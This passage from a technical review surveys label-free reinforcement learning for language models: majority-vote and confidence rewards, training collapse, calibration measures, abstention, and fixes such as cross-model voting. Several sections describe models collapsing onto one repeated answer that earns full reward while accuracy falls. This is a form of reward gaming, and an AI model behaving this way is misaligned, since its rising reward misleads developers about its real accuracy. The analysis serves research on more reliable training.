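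This could also explain how a model corrects answers that lose the vote. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps and tested it on 134 of the hardest MATH-500 problems, nearly all of them absent from the training set. The original model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of these problems. After training, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as they would expect from resampling. Only about three of the other 68 changed from right to wrong. Lin and colleagues found that their models learned far fewer problems, but those models trained repeatedly on the same problems they were tested on, so wrong votes had more chance to build up.

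Majority-vote training and training on correct answers moved the model in nearly the same direction at each step, but training on correct answers improved the majority answer much more. On the full MATH-500, 20 steps of majority-vote training raised the accuracy of a single solution by 23.7 percentage points, compared with 26.2 for training on correct answers. The accuracy of the majority answer rose only from 74.7% to 77.2%, compared with 84.5% for training on correct answers.

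### Can both explanations be right?

The two papers disagree most clearly about the value of more training problems. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* suggests using fresh and varied problems, because errors can build up when a model trains repeatedly on the same ones. In Ding's simplified model, a larger set of problems makes collapse more likely. In experiments by He and colleagues, a model trained on the same 32 problems for 600 steps stayed stable, while larger sets led to collapse, which is more consistent with Ding's result.

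*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* and Ding disagree less about batch size. According to the first, larger batches cancel out errors that don't share a direction. Ding also finds that larger batches help, because they reduce the random variation that starts the shared drift, but the benefit is small. In the simulations, making batches 16 times larger roughly doubled the number of problems a model could train on before collapse.

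Both explanations can be right if they describe different stages of training. Early on, the errors from wrong votes have little in common and mostly cancel out. But a preference for answering 0 would affect every problem in the same way, so larger batches wouldn't remove it. Ding's account describes how such a preference could start very small and grow.

The timing fits this interpretation. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* covers only the first 20 steps, whereas Shafayat and colleagues saw accuracy fall after several hundred. The early errors also had a slight common direction. Between steps 3 and 11, errors from different steps had an average cosine similarity of 0.030, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for the gradients from correct answers. The sum of these errors grew slightly faster than it would have if they had been unrelated.

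That small common part may be the start of the collapse, or it may be harmless. Neither paper tracked these errors in a language model through to a collapse. If the two-stage explanation is right, the errors should become more aligned before accuracy begins to fall.

### What carries over to factual questions

The large gains in mathematics probably don't carry over fully to factual questions, since the models improved by at most five points on GPQA Diamond, which requires scientific knowledge as well as reasoning. The smaller gains may be partly due to the multiple-choice format, which makes wrong answers more likely to agree.

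Maths problems also have more in common with each other than facts do. A model that learns to check its arithmetic on one problem can do the same on thousands of others, including some where its majority answer was wrong. But a model that learns to state one scientist's birthday consistently doesn't learn another's. Training might still teach a model to search its memory more carefully, but that can only help with facts it has already learned.

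The errors may also cancel out less well. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* predicts that votes will do worse where many problems share the same error, as with widespread misconceptions. A model that has learned a set of related myths could produce wrong votes that all push the model in a similar direction. Unrelated guesses about obscure birthdays would be less of a problem, though the model would learn little from a vote among guesses.

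Most of these maths tests count a solution as a failure whether it gives a wrong answer or no readable answer. If training mainly teaches a model to format its answers correctly, accuracy rises without an equal fall in false statements. SimpleQA avoids this problem by using three grades, which separate wrong answers from missing ones.

The risk of collapse carries over more easily than the gains, because a model can earn the reward on any subject by repeating one answer. The sucrose example even meets the strict definition of hallucination, since the model had worked out the correct amount and then stated a false one. On factual questions without known answers, the reward would keep rising during such a collapse and would look much the same as when the model was improving.

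## What training does to confidence, calibration and abstention

A collapsed model gives nearly the same answer every time, so it appears almost certain of everything when confidence is measured by agreement among samples. *No Free Lunch* (2025) notes that a majority-vote reward pushes a model's outputs towards a single certain answer, so confidence should rise even without a collapse. People often use confidence to decide which answers to check, so if training raises it on right and wrong answers alike, they can end up worse off even when the model is more accurate.

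### Measuring calibration

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. A program sorts $N$ answers into groups $B_1,\dots,B_M$ with similar confidence and calculates

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{accuracy}(B_m)-\mathrm{confidence}(B_m)\big|$$

Suppose a model gives 50 answers with 90% confidence, of which 35 are right, and 50 answers with 60% confidence, of which 30 are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 20 percentage points in the first group and zero in the second, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is $0.5\times0.2+0.5\times0=0.10$.

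A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) points out that always stating the overall success rate gives an ECE near zero. The model above is right 65% of the time, so if it gave every answer 65% confidence, it would have no calibration error, but its AUROC would be 0.5, the same as for guessing. A fair test therefore needs both ECE and AUROC.

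The Brier score judges each answer separately. It is the squared difference between the confidence $c$ and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. If an answer is right with probability $p$, the expected score is

$$p(1-c)^2+(1-p)c^2=(c-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

Only the first term depends on $c$, and it is zero when $c=p$. A proper scoring rule is a score that is best on average when the model outputs the true probability. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the expected score is 0.24 if the model outputs 60% and 0.33 if it outputs 90%.

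### Confidence during label-free training

In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) rewarded models for low entropy and plotted accuracy and confidence during training. Both rose together in Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AMC problems and in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MATH-500. They conclude that a model may be overconfident on some answers but is "well-calibrated overall".

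The curves don't establish that confidence matches accuracy. Training rewards confidence, so confidence would rise whether or not accuracy did, and the two averages can stay far apart even as both rise. Prabhudesai and colleagues report neither a calibration error nor separate confidence figures for right and wrong answers. They also found that accuracy was only weakly related to confidence in the words of the final answer, and more strongly related to confidence over the last part of the solution. They acknowledge that confident errors could make their method fail catastrophically.

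In other runs, confidence rose while accuracy fell. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) reports training Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with the self-certainty reward used by Intuitor. Self-certainty kept increasing while accuracy on MATH problems fell to zero.

A stable majority vote can also be misleading. In Lin and colleagues' MATH-500 run with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the share of sampled answers that were correct fell from 41.1% while the majority votes were still changing to 3.3% after they settled. These figures apparently cover only the problems on which the model got worse or stayed wrong.

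#### Overall confidence and the ranking of answers

*Temperature, Not Knowledge* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026) measured a simpler kind of label-free training in more detail. Qwen3-1.7B answered 3,000 trivia questions once each, then trained on its own answers without a vote to select them by agreement. After five rounds, the researchers tested it on 600 multiple-choice questions from other subjects.

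The original model was 96% confident on average but only 57% accurate, which left little room for its confidence to rise. The researchers therefore calibrated it first, by dividing its log-probabilities by a temperature and rescaling the resulting probabilities to sum to 1. With a temperature of 2, for example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.75 and 0.25. They used labels to choose a temperature of about 10.5 for the original model, then applied the same temperature to the trained model.

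| Measure | Before training | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 57.3% | 56.7% |
| AUROC of confidence | 0.711 | 0.704 |
| Accuracy of the most confident fifth of answers | 86.7% | 80.0% |

After training, the model's average confidence was 4.9 percentage points above its accuracy. Confidence had risen without any gain in accuracy, and the most confident answers contained more errors than before. But the AUROC barely changed, so confidence still distinguished right answers from wrong ones about as well as it had before training.

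Choosing a new temperature can correct an overall rise in confidence, but it generally can't repair a poor ranking. After each round, Sumit and colleagues chose the temperature that restored the average entropy of the calibrated starting model, which required no further labels. For all but one of the training methods they tried, the ECE was within 0.010 of what they got by choosing the temperature with labels. They still needed labels to calibrate the starting model.

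Training on one's own answers doesn't have to raise confidence. If a model trains on exact samples $y$ from its own distribution $p_\theta$, the average gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y)\big]=\nabla_\theta\sum_y p_\theta(y)=0$$

because the probabilities always add up to one. Sumit and colleagues traced the rise mainly to training on each answer twice, and partly to a sampling rule that leaves out unlikely words. With both removed, the entropy of the model's answers stayed flat, at 0.292 in the first round and 0.296 in the last, compared with a fall from 0.293 to 0.117 in the original set-up. They ran this test only once.

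A majority vote departs much further from exact sampling because it discards the rarer answers. Two other results suggest that this matters. When the model trained only on the half of its answers it was most confident about, its confidence ended up 4.6 points above its accuracy, while training on a random half left the two almost equal. This was also a single run. When the model trained on two exact samples for each question, whether or not they agreed, the AUROC rose to 0.742, but the model became underconfident by about seven points.

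*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) also found that overconfidence and ECE grew from round to round under three common self-improvement methods. Calibrating the model after training removed most of this error. Label-free training therefore commonly raises average confidence, but fully uniform confidence is an extreme that a model approaches as it collapses.

### Higher accuracy can leave a user worse off

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. A program then samples more answers to each question and removes the model's answer wherever the samples keep changing. This removes 30 wrong answers and 10 right ones, so the user sees 60 answers, 10 of them wrong.

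After consistency training, the model gets 64 answers right and 36 wrong, but all its answers are stable, so the program flags none of them and the user sees all 36 errors.

| Answers shown to the user | Right | Wrong | Withheld | Share of shown answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, without flags | 60 | 40 | 0 | 40% |
| Before training, with flags | 50 | 10 | 40 | 17% |
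| After training, with or without flags | 64 | 36 | 0 | 36% |

Accuracy has risen by four points, but the share of errors among the answers the user sees has more than doubled. Whether the user is worse off depends on how much harm an error does. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses $k$ points, the original model with flags scores $50-10k$ and the trained model scores $64-36k$. The original scores higher when $k$ is above about 0.54, so training leaves the user worse off unless an error does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good.

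The example assumes that training removes all disagreement. But in the experiment by Sumit and colleagues, flagging the least confident answers would have been nearly as useful after training as before. A developer could also keep a copy of the original model and use its disagreements to flag the trained model's answers, though this requires running both models.

### Overconfidence after training with labels

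Training with ground-truth labels can also make a model more confident. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that GRPO training with correct answers raised the probabilities of both right and wrong responses. Adding a reward for higher entropy reduced the overconfidence, while adding one for lower entropy made it worse. This finding is relevant to label-free methods because some of them reward only low entropy.

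*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues that the structure of these rewards causes overconfidence, because the best strategy is to put all the probability on a single correct solution. This seems too strong, since any mixture of correct solutions earns the same reward, but the reward doesn't encourage a model to remain uncertain either.

Calibration depends on the training method as well as the labels. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026), GRPO improved accuracy more than supervised fine-tuning but left the model overconfident, while the fine-tuned model was much better calibrated. Instruction tuning can also make a model too certain. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025), Cao, Valiant and Liang found that it left the largest models with too little entropy, although they judged this against the models' prediction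 error on human text and did not compare confidence with accuracy.

A developer who finds overconfidence after consistency training can't assume the missing labels caused it. The clearest test is to train the same model twice with the same reward formula, once using correct answers and once using majority votes.

### Calibration needs a link to the truth

Pres and colleagues treat calibration as consistency between a model's stated confidence and its performance. The model states its chance of answering a question correctly and then answers it several times, and a proper scoring rule compares the stated chance with the share of right answers. They note that, unlike in their other examples, the model can't calculate this share itself, because that requires knowing which answers are right.

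Without information about which answers are correct, training can only teach a model to predict how often it will agree with itself. Suppose 80% of a model's samples agree on each of 100 questions, and the model states 80% confidence each time. It is well calibrated if the majority answer is right on 80 questions, but badly overconfident if it is right on 40. The samples could be identical in both cases.

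#### Rewarding accurate confidence

RLCR, a method by Damani and colleagues, uses labels to supply the missing link. As Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TTCL*, describe it, the model writes both an answer and its confidence $c$, and receives the reward

$$r=z-(c-z)^2$$

where $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. (These are not the Zhang and colleagues who trained Llama models on their own verdicts.) A right answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99, while a wrong one with the same confidence loses 0.81. If an answer is right with probability $p$, the expected reward is $p^2-(c-p)^2$. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability.

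Zhang and colleagues also tested this formula with the majority answer in place of the correct one. Their own method, test-time calibration learning (TTCL), keeps the majority-vote reward for the answer but trains the stated confidence towards the share of samples that gave that answer. For example, if 60% of samples name one person, the target is 60%, whereas training on the majority label would treat that person as certainly right.

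The table shows the ECE for each method. NQ is a set of factual questions taken from Google searches. The models trained with labels had access to the answers to the test questions, so their scores are a best case.

| Model and questions | Before | Correct answers (RLCR) | Majority answer as label | Share of samples (TTCL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, AMC | 0.383 | 0.054 | 0.158 | 0.091 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 0.739 | 0.004 | 0.595 | 0.065 |
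| Qwen3-8B, AMC | 0.338 | 0.028 | 0.249 | 0.168 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 0.753 | 0.074 | 0.450 | 0.120 |
| Qwen3-4B, NQ | 0.859 | – | 0.836 | 0.155 |
| Qwen3-8B, NQ | 0.873 | – | 0.751 | 0.190 |

Training on majority labels left the models badly overconfident on factual questions, as the formula predicts. When the samples converge on one answer, the chance of matching the label approaches 100%, and so does the confidence that earns the most reward.

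TTCL avoids much of this problem by keeping a record of earlier disagreement. It starts with the share of the original model's responses that gave each answer, then moves those shares only 1% of the way towards the current model's shares after each pass through the questions. The stated confidence can therefore still reflect how much the original model's answers varied, even as the trained model's answers converge.

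This is the best evidence that label-free training can improve calibration. The starting models were so overconfident that almost any reduction in confidence would have lowered the ECE, but their confidence also became better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. On NQ, Qwen3-4B's AUROC rose from 0.705 to 0.848, and its accuracy from 8.6% to 10.6%.

The improvement still depends on agreement tracking the truth. Let $s$ be an answer's share of the samples and $p$ its true chance of being right. The difference between TTCL's squared error and the ideal one is

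$$(c-s)^2-(c-p)^2=(p-s)(2c-s-p)$$

The last factor is at most 2 in absolute value, so the average difference is at most twice the average gap between $s$ and $p$. This guarantee is useful if the gap is small. But when every sample repeats the same error, $s$ is 1 and $p$ is 0, so TTCL would teach the model to state the error with full confidence.

#### Limits of labelled calibration

Calibration learned from labels on one subject may not carry over to another. Training Qwen3-8B with RLCR on a separate set of maths problems lowered its ECE on AMC from 0.338 to 0.080, but its ECE on NQ only fell from 0.873 to 0.730. Further training with TTCL on the NQ questions lowered its ECE on NQ to 0.290.

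Calibration rewards can also make confidence less informative. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that RLCR and two similar methods improved Brier score and ECE but lowered AUROC during training. The models tried only a few confidence levels for each question, so the reward had few levels to compare. Supervised training on confidence beforehand improved all three measures.

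Training can avoid that trade-off. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict whether it would complete simulated household tasks. Four calibration rewards that used labels cut ECE from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115, and raised AUROC early in the tasks by 0.048 to 0.101.

### Learning to decline

A calibrated model can still state many falsehoods. After TTCL, Qwen3-4B had an ECE of 0.081 on SimpleQA but answered only 2.4% of the questions correctly. It had mostly learned to attach low confidence to wrong answers. Either the model or a program around it has to withhold those answers to prevent the false statements.

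Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary tests discourage abstention. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns 0, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Models that are trained or selected for high scores on such tests learn to guess.

Their remedy is to state a confidence target $t$ and subtract $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A guess that is right with probability $p$ then has an expected score of

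$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. With a target of 75%, an error costs three points. In the 100-answer example, the original model with flags scores higher than the trained one for any target above 35%, whereas ordinary scoring favours the trained model by 64 to 50.

A majority-vote reward has the same flaw when the program ignores answers such as "I don't know", since declining earns nothing and a popular guess earns 1. If the program counts declining as an answer, the result depends on whether any single guess is more common. Suppose a model asked for someone's birthday declines in 20% of samples and spreads its guesses over many dates, none of which reaches 20%. "I don't know" wins the vote, and training makes the model decline every time. But if 40% of the samples give the same wrong date, that date wins and the model learns never to decline.

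#### Small rewards for refusals

Wang and colleagues used labels to avoid that outcome. They gave 1 point for a right answer, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for a wrong answer, so guessing is better than refusing only if the model has more than a 10% chance of being right. MiMo, a 7-billion-parameter model, improved much as Qwen3-4B did, with wrong answers on TriviaQA falling from 61.5% to 27.9%.

MiMo learned to decline questions much faster than it learned to answer them correctly. On TriviaQA, most of the drop in wrong answers came within the first 40 training steps, when accuracy had risen only slightly. This suggests that the model already had some information about which answers were unreliable and mainly lacked an incentive to use it.

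#### Declining when semantic entropy is high

Semantic entropy can supply that signal without labels. In 2024, Tjandra and colleagues proposed fine-tuning a model to decline questions on which its semantic entropy is high. In a simple version, the training target is "I don't know" if the entropy is above a threshold, and one of the model's own answers otherwise.

If a model learned this perfectly in the 100-answer example, it would give 50 right answers and 10 wrong ones and decline the other 40 questions, without extra samples each time. It would also be consistent, since it would decline the same 40 questions every time.

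Kalai and colleagues' SimpleQA experiment gives a rough idea of how many right answers a model loses by abstaining, although it involved no training. Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 each avoided roughly two errors for every right answer they withheld. A trained model might do worse, because it would have to predict from a single attempt whether its answers to a new question would disagree.

A developer can choose an entropy threshold for abstention without labels, for example by making the model decline the 20% of questions with the highest entropy, but needs labels to measure how many errors this avoids. No threshold catches errors that the model repeats in every sample.

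A program that uses semantic entropy to select which answers to keep has to measure it before majority-vote training, while the model's guesses still vary. Afterwards, many of those guesses may have become stable, and the program would keep them too.

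## Additions meant to keep agreement tied to truth

Majority-vote training can collapse because the model's own answers determine its reward. Researchers have tried to prevent this by changing how the vote works, using a second model's vote, or checking answers against something outside any model. Others keep the reward unchanged and limit the training instead.

### Rewordings and a slower copy

*Co-rewarding* changes the vote in two ways. In the first, the model answers a question and a reworded version of it, and training rewards each answer for matching the majority answer to the other version. An answer that depends on one wording therefore earns little. A model that answered 0 to every question would still earn the full reward.

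In the second addition, the majority answer comes from a teacher, a copy of the model that changes more slowly. After each training step, the teacher's parameters move slightly towards the model's. If the teacher keeps 99% of its old values each time, it takes about 69 steps to move halfway towards a sudden change in the model. A model that suddenly starts answering 0 therefore loses reward, because the teacher's majority answers are still the old ones. But the teacher contains no facts that the model lacks. If the teacher's majority answer for Brazil's capital is Rio, training moves the model towards that wrong answer, and later updates move the teacher the same way.

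After training on MATH problems, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 81.2% on MATH-500 with rewordings and 80.8% with the slow teacher, compared with 79.8% with ordinary majority votes and 82.6% with correct answers. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, both new methods beat training on correct answers, with 93.7% and 92.4% against 87.3%. However, the untrained model scored only 27.8% on GSM8K in this study, while *Dual Consensus* (Du, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reported 88.3% for the same model. Most of the apparent improvement on GSM8K therefore probably comes from answer format or other details of the test.

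Du and colleagues also trained this model on the harder DAPO problems. Its average over eight tests was 50.2% with rewordings, 50.0% with the slow teacher and 50.2% with ordinary majority votes. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct did benefit, scoring 30.6% with rewordings and 29.3% with the slow teacher, against 27.8% with majority votes. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the reworded questions, which came with the method's original code. The version with rewordings therefore gets some outside help, although Qwen3-32B supplied no answers.

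### A second vote after unlearning

Du and colleagues' own method looks for answers that survive a disturbance. The model first answers a question 16 times. A program then makes a temporary copy of the model and trains it for one step to make those answers less likely, with the largest penalty on the words the model was surest of. The copy answers the question another 16 times. If an answer has a share $p_0$ of the first set and $p_1$ of the second, its score is the harmonic mean

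$$S=\frac{2p_0p_1}{p_0+p_1}$$

which is high only if both shares are high. The model gets 1 point for the answer with the highest score and half a point for the winner of the first vote, if that is a different answer.

Suppose the model starts with the probabilities in the capitals example, and unlearning changes Rio from 0.5 to 0.2, Brasília from 0.3 to 0.4 and São Paulo from 0.2 to 0.4. The scores are then 0.29, 0.34 and 0.27, so Brasília, the true answer, scores highest. But unlearning uses no information about truth and also weakens favourites that are true. If it lowered Canberra from 0.6 to below 0.4, Sydney would score highest. The method helps only if false favourites lose more probability than true ones during unlearning.

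On the eight tests, Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 50.9%, which is 0.7 percentage points better than with majority votes and 2.6 points worse than with correct answers. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct reached 31.4%, almost the same as with correct answers (31.5%).

The new vote seems to contribute little to these gains. When Du and colleagues replaced the harmonic mean with an ordinary majority vote and changed nothing else, Qwen3-8B-Base's average on five tests fell only from 56.3% to 56.0%. Their rule for when to train on the copy's answers mattered more. The full method uses those answers only while the model mostly agrees with itself, and using them throughout training lowered the average to 53.4%. Du and colleagues acknowledge that if both votes favour the same wrong answer, their method can reinforce it.

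### Agreement between the reasoning and the answer

Signs that an answer is wrong may appear in the reasoning before it. In *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, Zhang and colleagues split each solution into steps. At each step, they measure the probability the model assigns to every final answer that appeared in its samples. A solution's consistency is the share of steps at which its own answer is the most probable. Its volatility is how far into the solution a different answer was last the most probable.

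On MMLU, average consistency was 0.82 for right answers and 0.24 for wrong ones. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, it was 0.89 and 0.27. But Zhang and colleagues looked only at questions on which the samples disagreed. If every sample gives the same wrong answer, there is no other answer to compare it with, so its consistency is automatically 1.

Zhang and colleagues' method, CoVo, rewards high consistency and low volatility, and adds a bonus for less predictable reasoning to keep the samples varied. In three models trained on maths problems, it beat majority-vote training by only 0.2 to 0.4 points on MATH-500 (one or two problems out of 500) and by 0.2 to 0.9 points on CommonsenseQA. They also report that their reward stayed accurate more reliably during training than a majority vote did, so the advantage might grow in longer runs.

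### Correcting errors in the reward

In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that studied self-consistent errors, ask which errors in a label-free reward do the most damage. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on arithmetic, starting with correct rewards and deliberately corrupting them. With the total error held constant, rewarding wrong answers did more harm than failing to reward right ones. Both errors weaken the useful update, but rewarding a wrong answer also makes that answer more likely.

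On the Brazil question, a majority vote produces both kinds of error, giving Rio a reward of 1 instead of 0 and Brasília 0 instead of 1, so 80% of the samples get the wrong reward. Rewarding each answer by its share of the samples, as in EMPO, lowers the average error from 0.80 to 0.50. On the Australia question, though, the majority vote produces no errors, while rewarding shares gives an average error of 0.40.

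Tan and colleagues therefore combine the two rewards and give more weight to the vote when confidence is high. Their method, reinforcement learning with ensembled rewards (RLER), pools the answers of several models, trains each model on different questions, and then merges them into one. They report that it improved on the best label-free alternative by 6.2% and came within 3.6% of training on correct answers.

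RLER uses more than one model, but merging usually requires models with the same architecture and a common origin. If that is true of RLER's models, they are more like versions of one model than independent sources, and the vote would still select an error they all started with.

### Models that label for each other

Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Co-RL*, train two separate models at once and reward each for matching the other's majority answer. They analyse a single question on which the models are right with probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$, and treat all wrong answers as one. If $V(p)$ is the chance that a majority vote is right, the average changes over time are

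$$\frac{dp_A}{dt}=q(p_A)\big(2V(p_B)-1\big),\qquad \frac{dp_B}{dt}=q(p_B)\big(2V(p_A)-1\big)$$

where $q$ is positive and sets the speed. Model A improves whenever B's vote is more likely to be right than wrong, whatever A's own favourite is. If $p_A+p_B=1$, one model leans towards the truth exactly as strongly as the other leans away from it, and the two changes cancel out. If the sum is above 1, both models end up right, and if it is below 1, both end up wrong. A model trained on its own votes ends up right only if it starts above 0.5.

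Yang and colleagues give an example with two models. On half of the questions, the first model is right with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.2. On the other half, these probabilities are swapped. Trained alone, each model would end up right on only half of the questions. Trained together, both would end up right on all of them, because their probabilities for the right answer add up to 1.1 on every question, compared with 0.9 for wrong answers.

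Joint training can just as easily do harm. If the probabilities were 0.8 and 0.1, each model trained alone would again end up right on half of the questions, but trained together they would end up wrong on all of them. Over all possible pairs of starting probabilities, joint training doubles the share for which both models end up right and the share for which both end up wrong, each from a quarter to a half. Joint training therefore helps if the model that is right tends to be surer than the model that is wrong.

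Yang and colleagues paired a Qwen model with a Llama model of similar size and gave one of them reworded questions. They trained the models on MATH problems and tested them on seven sets of maths, coding and science questions. The table shows average accuracy, and its "slow teacher" column shows the method from *Co-rewarding*.

| Model | Before | Own majority vote | Slow teacher | Other model's vote | Correct answers |
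|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1% | 47.3% | 45.6% | 49.3% | 47.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 38.7% | 43.1% | 41.8% | 43.9% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4% | 54.9% | 55.8% | 58.3% | 57.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 44.7% | 46.1% | 46.6% | 47.7% | 47.1% |

Labels from another model worked best every time, even better than correct answers. No vote can be more accurate than the correct answers, so the advantage over them must have another cause, such as the reworded questions or chance. The slow teacher did worse than an ordinary majority vote for the two smaller models.

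Joint training was also more stable. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct both lost accuracy late in training when trained on their own votes. The jointly trained versions each finished about 22 points higher on MATH-500.

A weaker model can help a stronger one, too. When Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B together, the larger model reached 57.4%, compared with 55.8% when the smaller model acted as a teacher without also learning from the larger one.

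#### When both models are wrong

The second model helps only where its errors differ from the first model's. Before training, exactly one model was right on 29–31% of the problems in Qwen–Llama pairs, compared with 19–25% in same-family pairs. Across 12 training runs, the gain over majority-vote training was larger when the two models disagreed more at the end of training (a correlation of 0.88).

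Those figures come from reasoning problems, and errors about facts may overlap more. Developers train different models on much of the same web text, so a myth common there is likely to mislead both models. If each gives the true answer only 10% of the time, they will teach each other the myth. The earlier measurements of overlap ranged from small to very large.

A second model can also supply facts that the first has not learned, which a vote among the first model's own answers cannot do. But the reward only strengthens answers that the first model already gives. If none of its samples is Brasília, none matches the second model's vote, so they all get a reward of 0 and the first model learns nothing from the question.

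### Another model's probabilities

Voting requires answers that a program can match, which is difficult for open-ended questions. Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, avoid this by having a second model, the verifier, read each answer. The reward is high if the verifier finds the words probable. For the total log-probability of an answer under the verifier $p_v$, the expected reward is

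$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[\log p_v(y\mid x)\big]=-\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_v)-H(p_\theta)$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the trained model's answers. The first term favours imitating the verifier and the second favours answers that don't vary. Without any other constraint, the best strategy is therefore to always write the answer that the verifier finds most probable. If the verifier prefers Rio, the trained model will learn to say Rio.

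Gorbett and Shirazi trained models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. Two stronger models judged the trained models' answers to 805 prompts against those of their starting versions. The trained models won 52.5% to 71.4% of comparisons, counting each tie as half a win.

Tests with different verifiers suggest that much of this improvement did not depend on a second model's knowledge. With the best verifier tested, Qwen2.5-0.5B won 70.0% of comparisons. It won 63.0% when it served as its own verifier and 55.8% when the verifier had random parameters. Using a different model therefore accounted for only about seven of the 20 points above an even split.

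The judges compared the answers' general quality, and the study did not count false statements. Gorbett and Shirazi acknowledge that their reward measures how unsurprising an answer is to the verifier, not whether it is correct. The verifier in their main experiments was an instruction-tuned model, so it can pass on what it learned from human examples or preferences, even though the new training uses no labels.

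### Programs, proofs and existing text

He and colleagues distinguish these signals from what they call external rewards, which come from existing text or from problems that are easier to check than to solve. For example, finding the factors of 8,633 takes many attempts, but a program can check the answer by multiplying 89 by 97. Similarly, a proof checker can test each step of a formal proof.

He and colleagues argue that external rewards may escape the limit set by a model's initial knowledge. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a model with self-verification, in which it checks its own solutions. Performance kept improving, without the collapse they had seen with other label-free rewards. Although the same model does the checking, they count the reward as external because it relies on checking being easier than solving, rather than on the model's confidence.

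That difference is mostly missing when a model recalls facts from memory. This may be why training on matching answers and verdicts helped Alpaca-30B more with arithmetic than with trivia.

Rewards based on existing text are more promising for facts. RPT, a 2025 method by Dong and colleagues (described in He et al.), rewards a model for correctly predicting the next word of a document. In a related method, RLP, a model writes reasoning before each prediction and gets a reward if the reasoning makes the real next word more probable. A document that names Brasília as Brazil's capital can then correct a model that prefers Rio. The training is no longer label-free, because the document acts as a label, but the developer avoids paying people to write answers. Documents also contain myths, and predicting a myth earns the same reward as predicting a fact.

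Another method, DuPO, rewards a model for reconstructing its input from its output. This makes sense for translation, where translating a sentence back should recover its meaning. It would be a poor test of facts, because a model that wrongly named Rio de Janeiro as a country's capital could still infer from its answer that the question was about Brazil.

Programs can check a few everyday facts, such as the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK" or a person's age on a given date. They can also detect some impossible claims, such as a prize awarded before the winner's birth. But to check who won the prize, a program needs a record of the winners, which is a source of ground-truth labels.

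A developer with only a few labels could mix them into training. This should help most with linked facts, such as the heights of mountains, and least with unrelated facts, such as birthdays.

### Small datasets and early stopping

The simplest safeguard is to train on a small dataset. He et al. found that this prevents collapse even when all of the model's initial majority answers are wrong, so they recommend label-free rewards for test-time training on small sets of questions.

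Du and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on the test questions using majority votes, which raised its average over four tests from 38.8% to 52.1%. Using their own method instead raised it to 53.6%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, majority votes raised accuracy from 32.3% to 43.1%, a much larger gain than Zuo and colleagues found on the same questions.

A model can avoid collapse and still become certain of its errors, so a system that abstains when answers disagree has to use answers the model gave before training.

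Early stopping is another option, but models collapse at such different times that a stopping point that works for one may be far too late for another.

He et al. measure this difference between models with the Model Collapse Step, the point at which a model collapses during label-free training. Models that collapse later tend to gain more from reinforcement learning in general, so a developer can use a short label-free run to choose which model is worth training at greater expense. Measuring this doesn't make collapse less likely.

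Some signs of collapse are visible without labels, such as the jumps in reward and KL divergence that Shafayat and colleagues saw. When Yang and colleagues rewarded models for low entropy or high confidence, answers became excessively long and rewards varied less and less. A developer can tell from these signs that something has gone wrong, but not when accuracy was highest.

Finding the best stopping point therefore requires labels. With 100 labelled questions and a true accuracy of 70%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about 4.6 points, which is small enough to notice a collapse but too large to detect most of the differences between the methods above. With 1,000 questions, it falls to about 1.4 points. Developers may need labels for other settings too. Du and colleagues found that each model needed its own unlearning rate, because too high a rate ruins the copy's reasoning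 and too low a rate leaves false favourites in place.
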